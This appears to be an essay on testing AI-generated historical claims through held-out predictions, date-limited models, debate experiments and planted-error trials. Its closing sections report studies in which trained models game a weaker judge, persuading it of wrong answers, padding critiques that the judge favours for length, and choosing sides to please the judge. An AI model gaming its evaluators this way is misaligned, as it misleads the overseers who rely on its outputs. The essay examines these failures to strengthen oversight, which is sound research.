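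None of these checks reveals a document that nobody opened. A reader would also need a search log that shows which catalogues and series the model consulted, which words and dates it used, and which searches failed. İlter published the stored results of every lookup so that others can repeat the audit on the same evidence. A model that works through search tools could produce such a log with almost no extra work.

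A log for Aldercombe might show that the model never looked for the overseers' accounts, in which case the historian should ask it to look for them. Or it might show that the model looked and found that nobody had scanned them, in which case she should write to the record office. The log would not show whether the model read something inconvenient and ignored it. If reviewers began to reward long logs, models could fill them with pointless searches, and Onweller and colleagues give some reason to think this would make the answers worse. It would be more useful to check whether the log includes a search for the record most likely to prove the claim wrong.

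## Whether claims can be tested on evidence the model has not seen

Historians can have a model predict what a record contains before anyone opens it, which is a harder test than reading the model's search log. They can't rerun 1766 with poor relief unchanged, but archives hold many documents that no model has read, and a claim about the past often implies something about what those documents contain. Checking these predictions is as close as most historians can come to running an experiment. How much they learn depends on what the model predicted.

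### What a successful prediction is worth

Suppose a historian gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that a cut in relief caused the Aldercombe riot. The overseers' accounts then turn up in a solicitor's attic. Before anyone reads them, the model predicts that in the fortnight before the riot the overseers stopped paying most of the people whom the magistrate later charged. The historian thinks the accounts would show this with probability 0.6 if the claim is true, since the clerk may have been careless or the magistrate may have charged the wrong people. If the claim is false, it would take a coincidence, with a probability of 0.02. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the claim once the historian has found the predicted pattern:

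$$\frac{0.3\times0.6}{0.3\times0.6+0.7\times0.02}=\frac{0.18}{0.194}\approx0.93.$$

Now suppose the model had predicted only that the accounts would show hardship in the parish that summer. Bread was expensive across England, and every rival explanation predicts hardship too, so the historian expects to find it with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. Finding it raises the probability of the claim only from 0.3 to 0.33.

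The second prediction was more likely to succeed, but the first find is stronger evidence because strength depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 30 for the first find and 1.125 for the second. Even ten independent finds of the weaker kind would raise the claim's probability only to 0.58. A claim that is compatible with almost any document can therefore be confirmed many times without becoming much more credible.

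If the accounts do not show the predicted pattern, the probability that the claim is true falls to about 0.15. It does not fall to zero because even a true claim had a 40% chance of failing this test.

The calculation assumes that the model had not seen the accounts. If it had read a transcription, it could have built its explanation to fit them, and would then "predict" them correctly whether or not the explanation was right. If there is a one in ten chance that this happened, a successful prediction raises the probability of the claim to 0.70 instead of 0.93.

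### Recording the prediction first

A fair test would have four steps.

1. The historian writes down the prediction before anyone opens the document, along with the date, the model's version and the sources it has already consulted.
2. The historian names the document and states what would count for the claim, what would count against it and what would settle nothing.
3. Somebody else reads the document without knowing what the model predicted.
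4. The historian reports every prediction, including the failures and the documents that turned out to be lost.

Without the second step, a historian can too easily rescue a claim. If the accounts showed that relief had risen, the historian could say that the rioters had expected it to rise further. The third step guards against wishful reading. Humphries, for example, already knew the name he hoped to confirm when he read Chabot's diary.

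The reader could also go through the accounts of nearby parishes that stayed quiet, since the numbers in the calculation are just guesses without a comparison like this. If their overseers stopped paying just as many people in the same fortnight, such cuts were common that autumn and the historian's figure of 0.02 was far too low. With a figure of 0.3, the same find would raise the probability of the claim only to 0.46.

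Counting failures matters because models can easily make many predictions. If a model makes 50 false claims, each about a different parish, and each has a 2% chance of being confirmed by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be. An article that reported only the confirmed claim would look like strong evidence. A full count would also begin to show how often a model's confident claims are wrong.

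### Inscriptions with hidden letters

When researchers already know the answers, they can measure how often a model is wrong without waiting for new documents to turn up. For example, they can hide some letters in the surviving text of an ancient inscription and compare the model's restoration with the original. *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) introduced Ithaca, a model that restores Greek inscriptions. In tests on artificial gaps, Ithaca was right 62% of the time. Human experts were right 25% of the time on their own and 72% of the time with Ithaca's suggestions.

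Aeneas, the Latin successor to Ithaca, was trained on a collection of more than 176,000 inscriptions. Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) reports that for gaps of up to ten characters, the right restoration was among the model's 20 best guesses 73% of the time. When the length of the gap was unknown, the figure was 58%. In both cases, a historian still has to choose among the 20. Aeneas also matched inscriptions to the right one of 62 Roman provinces 72% of the time.

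In the accompanying study, 23 historians worked on 60 inscriptions from the test set, first alone and then with help from Aeneas. Alone, they got 39% of the characters wrong, according to ZME Science's *Google's DeepMind builds AI that helps archaeologists piece together Roman writings*. Nature Asia reports that historians working with Aeneas restored and placed inscriptions better than either the historians or the model alone. The historians found the context it suggested useful in 90% of cases, and their confidence rose by 44%. These last two figures are weaker evidence, because a persuasive wrong suggestion would also raise confidence.

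Eniscuola's *Artificial intelligence completes and reads Latin inscriptions* reports that Aeneas came within about 13 years of the accepted dates, while the experts were off by 31 years on average. But many inscriptions carry no date, and the accepted dates are ranges that historians have proposed. A model can match those ranges closely and still repeat any mistakes in them.

Google DeepMind also tried Aeneas on the *Res Gestae*, the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements, whose date historians dispute. The model's estimate had a small peak around 10–1 BCE and a larger one at 10–20 CE, which matched the two main theories. The estimate summarizes the debate but can't settle it, because nobody knows the true date and the model learned to date inscriptions from dates historians had assigned.

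Letters hidden for a test may also be easier to restore than letters that are actually missing. Many inscriptions repeat stock phrases, and when damage falls on one, an editor has probably restored it already. The gaps that still puzzle historians are likely to include more names and unusual wording, so accuracy on artificial gaps probably overstates accuracy on the gaps that matter most.

### Reading scrolls that nobody can open

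The eruption of Vesuvius in 79 AD turned the scrolls in a villa at Herculaneum into lumps of carbon that fall apart when anyone tries to unroll them. The Vesuvius Challenge is a prize competition to read them from X-ray scans. Its software traces the rolled sheet inside the scan, flattens it and marks where it detects ink. Specialists in ancient papyri then read the letters.

Vesuvius Challenge's *An entire Herculaneum scroll has been read for the first time* (2026) announced the first reading of a sealed scroll from end to end. Only the lower parts of about 22 columns of Greek survive. The text is from a work on ethics. Its author was probably a Stoic, because the last column names Aristocreon, a nephew of the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus.

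A sealed scroll has no known text to check a reading against, so nobody can calculate an error rate like those for Aeneas. Software or an eager reader may find letters in random marks. The best safeguard so far came from another scroll, which contestants had partly read in 2023. A later scan at higher resolution made the ink directly visible, and the ink matched their reading one-to-one. The scan did not exist when the contestants made their reading, so they could not have fitted the reading to it, and the comparison was a test on held-out evidence.

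A third scroll allows another such test. The team read its title as Book 8 of *On Gods* by the philosopher Philodemus. If that reading is right, the columns inside should discuss the gods.

*Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years* (Henderson and Nicolardi, 2026) describes how the judges decide whether letters are real. To win a $50,000 prize, contestants had to recover ten readable characters within four square centimetres. The judges reviewed 25 submissions, and several teams found the same eight letters, *τοδιαυτο*. The next marks could have been a *mu* or a *nu*, and the papyrologists did not agree for almost a month. Then Liam Warner and Nicola Bodill submitted a clearer image that showed a diagonal stroke for the first time, and the papyrologists agreed on *αι*.

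The passage probably reads "that which is in itself desirable", which also occurs in Aristotle. The parallel supports the reading, but a classicist hoping to find philosophy might have supplied the same words from memory. It is therefore reassuring that the judges waited for the stroke before accepting the reading. The teams' agreement is also useful, but they all relied on the same scan, and a flaw in it could have misled them all.

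The published reading has dots under four of its letters, which usually means the editor is unsure of them. This convention will matter more as models start to fill gaps as well as find ink. The Austrian Academy of Sciences is developing a model called Apollo to restore Greek papyri. A reader commenting on languagehat's *AI Model for Ancient Papyri* (2026) asks that editions using AI keep what can be read separate from what is conjecture. The same rule would be useful for Thomas Pike's examination. If damp had destroyed a line and a model filled it with "the overseers had stopped his relief", the words might reflect what magistrates' clerks usually wrote rather than what Pike said.

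### Pots that look right

A restoration can also be judged by its appearance. IberianVoxel, a system that Khosrowi and Finn discuss, completes broken pots from ancient Iberia as three-dimensional models. One part of the system generates shapes, and the other checks whether they look like scans of real pots. The first part learns to produce shapes that pass this check.

Archaeologists surveyed as part of the evaluation thought the system had captured the Iberian style and rated the pots between "good" and "very good". These ratings are useful if a museum wants a plausible replica, but they don't show that a particular pot had the rim the system gave it, because many different rims could fit the style. The system also learned to produce plausible pots, so ratings of plausibility are a poor check on it.

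Researchers could measure accuracy by scanning complete pots, hiding part of each one and comparing the system's version with the hidden part. They could report the error in millimetres.

### Evidence or only a hypothesis

Suppose a system had passed many tests of this kind and then reconstructed the rim of a pot whose original rim nobody had found. An archaeologist might want to use the reconstructed rim to argue that the pot came from a distant workshop. Khosrowi and Finn ask whether the reconstruction would be evidence for that argument or only a hypothesis that itself needs evidence.

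Philosophers have had a similar debate about computer simulations. Sceptics argue that a simulation only works out the consequences of its builders' assumptions, so its results are predictions rather than evidence. Wendy Parker replies that the results can still be "higher-order evidence", meaning evidence that other evidence exists. An archaeologist who cannot examine thousands of pots learns something from a reliable system about what those pots suggest.

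Khosrowi and Finn think at least this much is true of generative AI, and they explore a bolder possibility. Nobody has equations for the style of Iberian pottery, so a system has to find its own way of representing it, and it may find patterns that no expert could. On one view, those patterns were already in the pots. On another, a pattern comes into existence only when a person or a system works out a way to represent it. If the second view is right, the output could be new "synthetic evidence". They don't claim that such evidence would settle anything by itself, and say researchers would still have to interpret it.

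For a working historian, the error rate matters more than the label. Aeneas names the right province for 72% of inscriptions. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the other 61 provinces, it would name any particular wrong one less than half a percent of the time, and its answer would favour the named province over any other by a ratio of more than 150. But mistakes probably cluster among neighbours. If Aeneas assigned a tenth of one province's inscriptions to the province next door, the ratio between those two would be only about 7. Its answer is evidence in either case, and tests with known answers show how strong that evidence is. An expert rating that a pot is plausible doesn't provide such a ratio.

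The label does matter when historians add up their evidence. If a historian has already studied the similar inscriptions that Aeneas based its answer on, the answer partly repeats them, so counting both would count some evidence twice.

*Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science* (2025) considers how scientists can rely on AI systems that sometimes produce false information. Its main example, AlphaFold, predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientific theory guided AlphaFold's training, and its confidence scores help researchers screen out errors. Historians have much less theory to build into a model. They could use confidence scores, but only after checking that answers with high scores are right more often than answers with low ones.

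### Models that stop at a date

Testing a model on past events is harder because its training data usually includes their outcomes. A historian can give a current model the newspapers of early 1914 and ask whether war was likely, but the model has already been trained on accounts of the war. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight. They compare the model to a historian studying the Munich Agreement of 1938 who cannot forget what followed.

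In *TEMPO*, Zhang (2026) trained two models to use only evidence from before a given date, which cut leakage of later information from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. But *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that a model can benefit from later reports even if it never saw the test question. Only questions whose outcomes came after the model's training data ended avoid this problem.

A more thorough solution is to train a model only on old texts. Göttlich's team built the Ranke-4B family, with cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie-1930, a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained a smaller model, TypewriterLM (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026).

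Such models could help to detect hindsight. Suppose a historian claims that educated people in 1913 could see a general war coming. Researchers could give a 1913 model and a modern one the same documents from 1913, then compare the probabilities they assign to sentences that predict such a war. If only the modern model assigns those sentences a high probability, the apparent foresight probably comes from hindsight. Talkie has a "modern twin" with the same design but trained on web text, which makes comparisons easier. Their training texts also differ in subject and quality, not only in date, so a difference between the models' results would need careful interpretation.

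In principle, every document written after the cut-off is also held-out evidence, so researchers could test thousands of predictions without visiting an archive. The first results suggest that the cut-offs mostly work, but they don't show that the models can forecast anything. Levine and colleagues gave Talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and found that it assigned a lower probability to the wording when the events came after 1930. Luo and colleagues found a similar drop for several date-limited models, but not for a modern one.

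Some information from after the cut-off still gets into these models. An earlier version of Talkie had information about Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and Levine and colleagues report that the released version has some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. This can happen when a library gives a book the wrong date or an old text has a modern introduction. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to later volumes of series that began before the cut-off, because the library's records gave only the year each series started.

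Luo's team also asked the models about particular events. Talkie's chat version showed some knowledge of at most 0.9% of the events after its cut-off, but it gave full and correct answers about only 34.5% of the events before it. For TypewriterLM, the second figure was at most 6.2%. Models that recall so little of their training data may have been trained on more text about later events than this test can reveal. Such leakage may become easier to detect, and more damaging, as these models improve.

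Talkie's answers aren't firmly anchored in 1930 either. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, Breen describes asking it 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. A historian who wanted to know what people expected in 1930 would get a mixture of views from across a century. Talkie's conversation also has modern influences, because Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge its answers during later training.

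*Chronologic* suggests a way around the second problem. It compared seven models by the probability they gave to real historical answers, and Talkie came first. But models trained only on historical text could not compete with commercial ones at writing answers. For now, a date-limited model is probably more useful for measuring these probabilities than for chatting.

The sources are a more basic limitation. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack object that Talkie learned only from printed English, probably written mostly by white, male and elite writers, and that its makers have not released the training data. They also see no proof that it can predict events. They argue that gaps in an archive are evidence too, because powerful people decided what to keep, and that a model cannot interpret what is missing.

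The published breakdown of TypewriterLM's sources supports the worry. Books from Harvard's library supply 97.7% of the text, while trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, supply 0.07%. Labourers like Thomas Pike would appear mainly when somebody else wrote about them. This is a serious objection to treating such a model as representative of its time. It matters less if the historian claims only to test what the printed record gave readers reason to expect.

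Some researchers hope to run experiments on history through simulation. Data & Society's *Can We Run Experiments on History with AI?* describes delaying a landmark novel by ten years in a simulation and watching how literature changes. This might suggest questions worth asking, but it is an experiment on the model rather than on the past, because nobody can check the result against a world in which the novel came out late.

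### Interpretations that predict no document

None of this machinery is needed for the Aldercombe accounts. If nobody has scanned them, they can't be in the model's training data, so a historian can check an ordinary model's predictions against them. The harder problem is that many historical claims don't lead to predictions that can be checked this way.

Suppose someone finds a magistrate's letter recording that a crowd accepted bread at a lower price and went home. The letter fits both Bohstedt's view of riots as bargaining and Thompson's moral economy. If the letter has a probability of 0.7 under each account, finding it favours neither.

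Historians can sometimes make an interpretation more testable by comparing many parishes. One parish's accounts would not show whether cuts in relief were an important cause of the riots of 1766, but accounts from fifty parishes might help. Historians would find it much harder to name a document that would show that a riot is better understood as politics than as hunger, or that farm labourers deserve a larger place in the story.

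Rewarding models for successful predictions would therefore teach them to propose claims about names, dates and payments, which documents can confirm, and to avoid claims about what the riots meant.

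## How to judge interpretations that no single document can settle

Historians have always made claims that no single document could confirm. Most readers want to know why the riots of 1766 happened and what they meant, and some answers are clearly worse than others. Few historians would now defend Rostow's chart of hunger and high prices as a complete account. Historians gave up that view without finding a document that refuted it, so they must have had another way to test it.

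### What makes one explanation better than another

The philosopher C. Behan McCullagh listed the considerations that historians typically weigh. Apologetics315's *7 Factors for Testing a Historical Hypothesis* (2010) reprints the list from a book by William Lane Craig. A hypothesis must first imply something about evidence that we can observe today. It should then do better than its rivals in five ways:

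- It explains a greater variety of evidence.
- It makes that evidence more probable.
- It fits better with what historians already accept.
- It needs fewer extra assumptions invented for the purpose.
- It conflicts with fewer accepted beliefs.

Finally, its lead should be so large that a rival is unlikely to overtake it after more research.

These criteria are sensible, but they don't specify how much weight each should get. One explanation of a riot may cover more of the evidence while another needs fewer assumptions, so careful historians can disagree about which is better. A model can also tailor its writing to the criteria, for example by claiming that its explanation covers all the evidence.

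In *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (2002), the philosopher Carol Cleland describes a more decisive procedure, in which researchers who study the distant past propose several hypotheses that can't all be true. They then look for a "smoking gun", a trace that one hypothesis explains clearly better than the others do.

Her example in *Common cause explanation and the search for a smoking gun* (2013) is the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, when the dinosaurs died out. Before 1980, palaeontologists were considering causes including climate change, disease, volcanoes, a nearby supernova and a meteorite. Then Luis and Walter Alvarez found high levels of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust, in sediment from the time of the extinction. That left two serious candidates, since the iridium could have come from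 a meteorite or from volcanoes, which carry material up from deep inside the Earth. Geologists later found quartz from the same period with a pattern of fractures known only from meteor craters and the sites of nuclear explosions, which favoured the meteorite.

Cleland thinks researchers can often hope for such a find because past events tend to leave far more traces than anyone needs to infer them. *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) replies that this doesn't follow, because an event can leave plenty of traces without leaving any that separate two particular hypotheses. A riot may leave court papers, newspaper reports and a bill for broken windows, which show that it happened but not why.

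Tucker (2004), in *Our Knowledge of the Past*, separates historical writing that produces probable knowledge of the past from interpretation, the finished product people read in textbooks and popular books. *The Limits of Historiographic Knowledge* (2009) describes part of historical writing as underdetermined, meaning that the evidence fits more than one account. Tucker also treats interpretation as partly a matter of values. Two historians who care about different things could agree on every document and still write different books. A reviewer of *Our Knowledge of the Past* did not find such a sharp division plausible, and has a point, because a single disputed interpretation usually contains both kinds of claims.

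### One battalion and two explanations

In July 1942 the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of nearly 500, received orders to shoot most of the Jews in the Polish town of Józefów. Their commander, Wilhelm Trapp, offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward.

Christopher Browning and Daniel Goldhagen both studied what the men told West German investigators in the 1960s. Browning argued in 1992 that they were ordinary men who killed largely because of peer pressure, deference to authority and the brutalising effect of war. Goldhagen argued in 1996 that they killed willingly because, like most Germans of the time, they were virulent antisemites who wanted the Jews eliminated.

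The best-known fact about Józefów, that a dozen men stepped out, does little to decide between the two explanations because both account for it. The others may have stayed because leaving meant looking weak and letting their comrades do the killing, as Browning argues, or because they had no objection to it, as Goldhagen argues.

Evidence about other victims might be more useful for choosing between the interpretations. That September, after the killing of a German sergeant, Trapp had orders to shoot 200 people in reprisal. His men shot nearly eighty Poles, then about 180 Jews from a nearby ghetto to fill the quota. Goldhagen's explanation fits this choice of victims well. But German policy had already condemned the Jews, so an obedient officer with no strong hatred of his own might have made the same choice.

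Browning pointed to a small group of men from Luxembourg who served in the battalion. If a specifically German antisemitism was the main cause, they should have behaved differently from the Germans. Witnesses hardly mentioned them, and Browning inferred that they behaved much like everyone else. This is the right kind of evidence to look for, but it is weak because the group was small and witnesses said so little about it.

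The two explanations also compete less directly than the meteorite and volcano explanations do. Browning never denied that antisemitism mattered, and pressure from comrades could have worked alongside it. Cleland's procedure needs hypotheses that exclude each other, such as "antisemitism alone was enough" and "most of these men would not have killed without pressure from the group". Evidence can count for or against each. No trace is likely to show whether antisemitism deserves 60% of the blame, or whether a book on the battalion should mainly be about Germany or human nature.

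The case suggests that interpretations can mostly be tested, though less easily. Historians can break them into narrower claims, look for evidence that favours one claim over another, and rule out versions that go too far. They still have to judge weight and importance, where evidence helps much less.

A historian can ask a model to do the first part of this work. For the Aldercombe riot, the model should identify the strongest rival to its explanation and a surviving record that would look different depending on which explanation is right. If it can't identify such a record, its explanation may only describe the riot.

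### Debates before a judge who has not read the text

Readers often don't know the best rival to an interpretation or the evidence against it. An opponent supplies both in debate, a method that AI researchers proposed in 2018 for supervising very capable models. Two debaters argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between the answers. The method depends on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

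Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate with people. The debaters, mostly from New York University's debating team, could read a science-fiction story. The judge saw only a question about the story, two possible answers and the debaters' arguments. In each turn, a debater could quote up to 250 characters of the story, which the software marked as genuine. The judge was roughly in the position of a reviewer who can't visit the archive but can see photographs of a few lines. Other judges had a single adviser instead, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

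The judge's score was

$$\log_2 p - 0.05t,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stopped at 90% would lose 0.15 points. Another round that raised the figure to 95% would reduce that loss to 0.07, which is worth the cost of 0.05. The rule rewarded judges for reporting their real confidence and for stopping when more argument would teach them little.

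Judges of debates were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for judges with a single adviser, and the debates were about a third shorter than the sessions with one adviser. The adviser had obscured the relevant evidence in 52% of the mistakes made by judges with one adviser, while the honest debater had missed an important point in 46% of the mistakes made by judges of debates. Greater skill at arguing should therefore make debates more reliable and single advisers less reliable. But debate had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

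Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find an advantage for debate with models, using questions about the same kind of story. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model kept the most persuasive, a method called best-of-n selection. With a single adviser, model judges became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive, as one would expect from selecting for persuasiveness. In debates they became more accurate, because the extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than it helped the opponent.

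Later studies used questions on which people already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, with groups balanced so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. The table gives the share of correct answers in all four studies.

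| Subject, debaters and judges | Before any argument | After one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, human debaters and judges (2023) | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Stories, model debaters, human judges (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Stories, model debaters and judges (2024) | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| COVID-19, model debaters, human judges (2025) | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| New technology, model debaters, human judges (2026) | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

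In each study with human judges, those who judged debates ended up about ten points more accurate than those with a single adviser. The debate judges in the 2026 study were still right only 58% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. But they had started ten points below the judges with one adviser and improved by 16 points, so the final difference understates how much debate helped.

In the COVID-19 study, much of debate's benefit came from keeping people who were already right from changing their minds. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions with one adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates. The advantage for sceptical judges was smaller and could have been chance.

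Results with model judges are mixed. In the 2026 study, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall may have been due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests a reason. In that study, one model proposed solutions to programming and logic problems, and another criticised them. The criticism helped the judge in three of five pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions plausibly matter for historians too. A critic who knows no more about Poor Law accounts than the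 reader does is unlikely to help.

### Questions with no answer key

Researchers could calculate all these accuracies because they knew the answers. Nobody can calculate accuracy for judgments about the cause of the Aldercombe riot. Another difficulty is that the judges always chose between one right answer and one wrong one, while two interpretations of a riot may both be wrong or both be partly right.

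In the stories, a debater could also quote the decisive passage. If nobody has scanned the overseers' accounts, neither side can quote them, and the judge may choose confidently between two arguments that both lack the best evidence. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story, which suggests that debaters help partly by finding evidence. Browning and Goldhagen worked from largely the same testimony, so a debate between them would probably help less than one about a story the judge hasn't read.

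In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had models debate 145 moral dilemmas and other contentious questions that have no known answers. When different debaters argued the same question, the judge model chose the same side about 85% of the time. The researchers suspect that its prior opinions played a large part. Some positions may also have been easier to defend, but without known answers, nobody can tell how much of the consistency came from good judgement.

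Agreement among several judges can't replace an answer key either. In the 2026 study, groups of three copies of the same model read each debate and then discussed it. Outnumbered copies gave up a right answer 26% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 18% of the time.

For interpretations, a debate is more useful for finding evidence than for reaching a verdict. Two models could argue about Aldercombe until they identified a fact they disagreed on, such as whether the overseers cut relief before or after the riot. A historian could then look it up. The debate need not be long. In Elasky's experiments, a single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

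### Accounts with planted errors

A debate also doesn't show how good a particular reader is at judging historical arguments. Organisers could measure that by giving the reader a mix of sound accounts and accounts with known flaws.

1. The organisers collect 40 short accounts that specialists have checked against the documents.
2. They plant one flaw in each of 20 accounts. Some flaws are invented documents. Others misquote a source, treat a prisoner's excuse as fact, or leave out a record that counts against the argument. The organisers also make harmless changes to the other 20, so that signs of editing don't give the flaws away.
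3. Evaluators accept or reject each account and explain why. They don't know how many accounts are flawed.
4. The organisers count the flaws that each evaluator caught and the sound accounts that each one rejected. Rejecting a flawed account for the wrong reason doesn't count as catching the flaw.

The second count is needed because an evaluator who rejects everything catches every flaw. Suppose one evaluator catches 16 of the 20 flaws but rejects 10 of the 20 sound accounts, while another catches 12 flaws and rejects only 2 sound accounts. Suppose each then reviews 200 real submissions, 20 of them flawed.

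| | Strict evaluator | Lenient evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed accounts rejected | 16 | 12 |
| Sound accounts rejected | 90 | 18 |
| Flawed share of what is accepted | 4.3% | 4.7% |

The strict evaluator catches four more flawed accounts than the lenient one but also rejects 72 more sound ones, and the share of flawed accounts among those it accepts is hardly any lower. A journal would probably prefer the lenient evaluator. That preference could change if flawed accounts were more common or did more damage.

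No one appears to have published such a trial with historical arguments. Elasky's experiments come closest, because they counted both kinds of mistake. Where the critic helped, the judge endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Those answers were computer programs and puzzle solutions, which software could check.

Forty accounts would give only a rough measure. An evaluator who catches 12 of 20 flaws might have a true detection rate anywhere between about 36% and 81%. Planted flaws may also be easier to notice than natural ones, since somebody had to think of them, so the organisers could include real mistakes that once fooled reviewers, such as Bellesiles's use of muster returns as a count of privately owned guns.

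The trial can test reasoning about an interpretation, but not the final choice between interpretations. Organisers can remove every mention of a rival explanation and see who notices, but they can't plant "the wrong view of food riots" because historians don't agree on which view is wrong.

### Asking for the opposite thesis

A single historian can run a simpler test in a few minutes. After reading the model's case that lost relief caused the Aldercombe riot, she gives the same documents to a model in a new session and asks for the best case that relief had nothing to do with it. If she finds both essays equally convincing, she should be less confident in the first one's explanation.

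Bayes' rule shows how worried. Suppose she gave the claim about relief a probability of 0.3 before reading anything, and a model can write a convincing essay 80% of the time whether a claim is true or false. Her probability after reading a convincing essay should be

$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.8}=0.3.$$

The essay's persuasiveness was not evidence, so she should return to her earlier belief, adjusted for whatever she learned from the documents. Nothing in the calculation lowers her probability below 0.3, so equal persuasiveness is a reason for caution but doesn't refute the claim. A good barrister can make a strong case for a guilty client, but that doesn't make other defendants any less innocent. The result may also depend more on the reader than on the claim, since someone who knew nothing about the period might find almost any two essays equally convincing.

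The better-written essay is also a poor guide to what the model would otherwise answer, let alone to what happened in 1766. In Carro's 2025 study, models won more debates when they argued for positions they already favoured. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments without knowing who had written them, it rated those against the position their writer favoured as clearer and more relevant.

In that study, the judge also strongly favoured whoever spoke second when debaters took turns, so the historian should have a colleague read the essays in the other order. Models tended to choose the side they expected the judge to like. She should therefore assign each side herself and keep her own opinion out of the instructions.

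The comparison is most useful when she asks what evidence she would have to dismiss to accept each essay. If accepting the case against relief means ignoring the overseers' accounts, while accepting the case for it means only doubting one newspaper report, she has found a difference that doesn't depend on style.

### When the tests become targets

The obvious objection is that each of these practices is another proxy. Models trained to win debates will learn whatever wins them. If journals use planted errors, models will learn to avoid the kinds of error that organisers tend to plant. A model trained to pass the opposite-thesis test could argue the opposite thesis weakly to make its first essay look better.

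In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it according to the verdicts of a weaker model acting as judge. With no opponent, it learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the same model also played a critic who argued against each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, still below the 77.3% reached by training on the correct answers themselves.

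But in early runs the critic learned to write longer and longer objections, and it won almost every time because the judge favored length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. They think debate training without such limits probably leads to this kind of exploitation normally, and they acknowledge that a short limit can prevent a critic from fully explaining a real flaw.

The objection is correct that debate can become a target, but it can still be a better target than the previous one. How long it stays better depends on how easily a model can learn the test.

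A test that changes regularly is harder to learn. Organisers can plant different errors each year, use different periods and archives, and replace the judges. They can also keep some accounts private. But each use of the private accounts reveals something about them, even if the organisers publish only a total score, because a company that submits enough versions of a model can keep the one that scores best. Organisers therefore have to replace the private accounts too, and specialists have to check every new one against the documents. Changing the test also makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's, unless some of the private accounts stay the same.

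Using several checks helps if they fail in different ways. Suppose three checks each let through 30% of bad accounts. If their failures are independent, only 2.7% of bad accounts pass all three, but if all three have the same weakness, the figure could be as high as 30%. Requiring accounts to pass every check also rejects more sound ones. If each check wrongly rejects 10% of sound accounts and those mistakes are independent, about 27% fail at least one. Requiring accounts to pass at least two of the three would reject only about 3% of sound accounts, but would let through about 22% of bad ones.

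Carro's 2026 study supports mixing judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven different models from 58% to 64%, while panels of seven copies of one model fell from 51% to 48%, a change that could have been due to chance. Increasing a panel from three members to seven made no significant difference. When human judges' votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it.

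Even with a varied panel, training would teach a model to exploit the tastes its members share, so at least one measure should not depend on a reader's impression. For Aldercombe, that measure could test a prediction about accounts that nobody has opened. If an interpretation has no such prediction to test, the measure could check whether the essay mentions the records that historians already know count against it.
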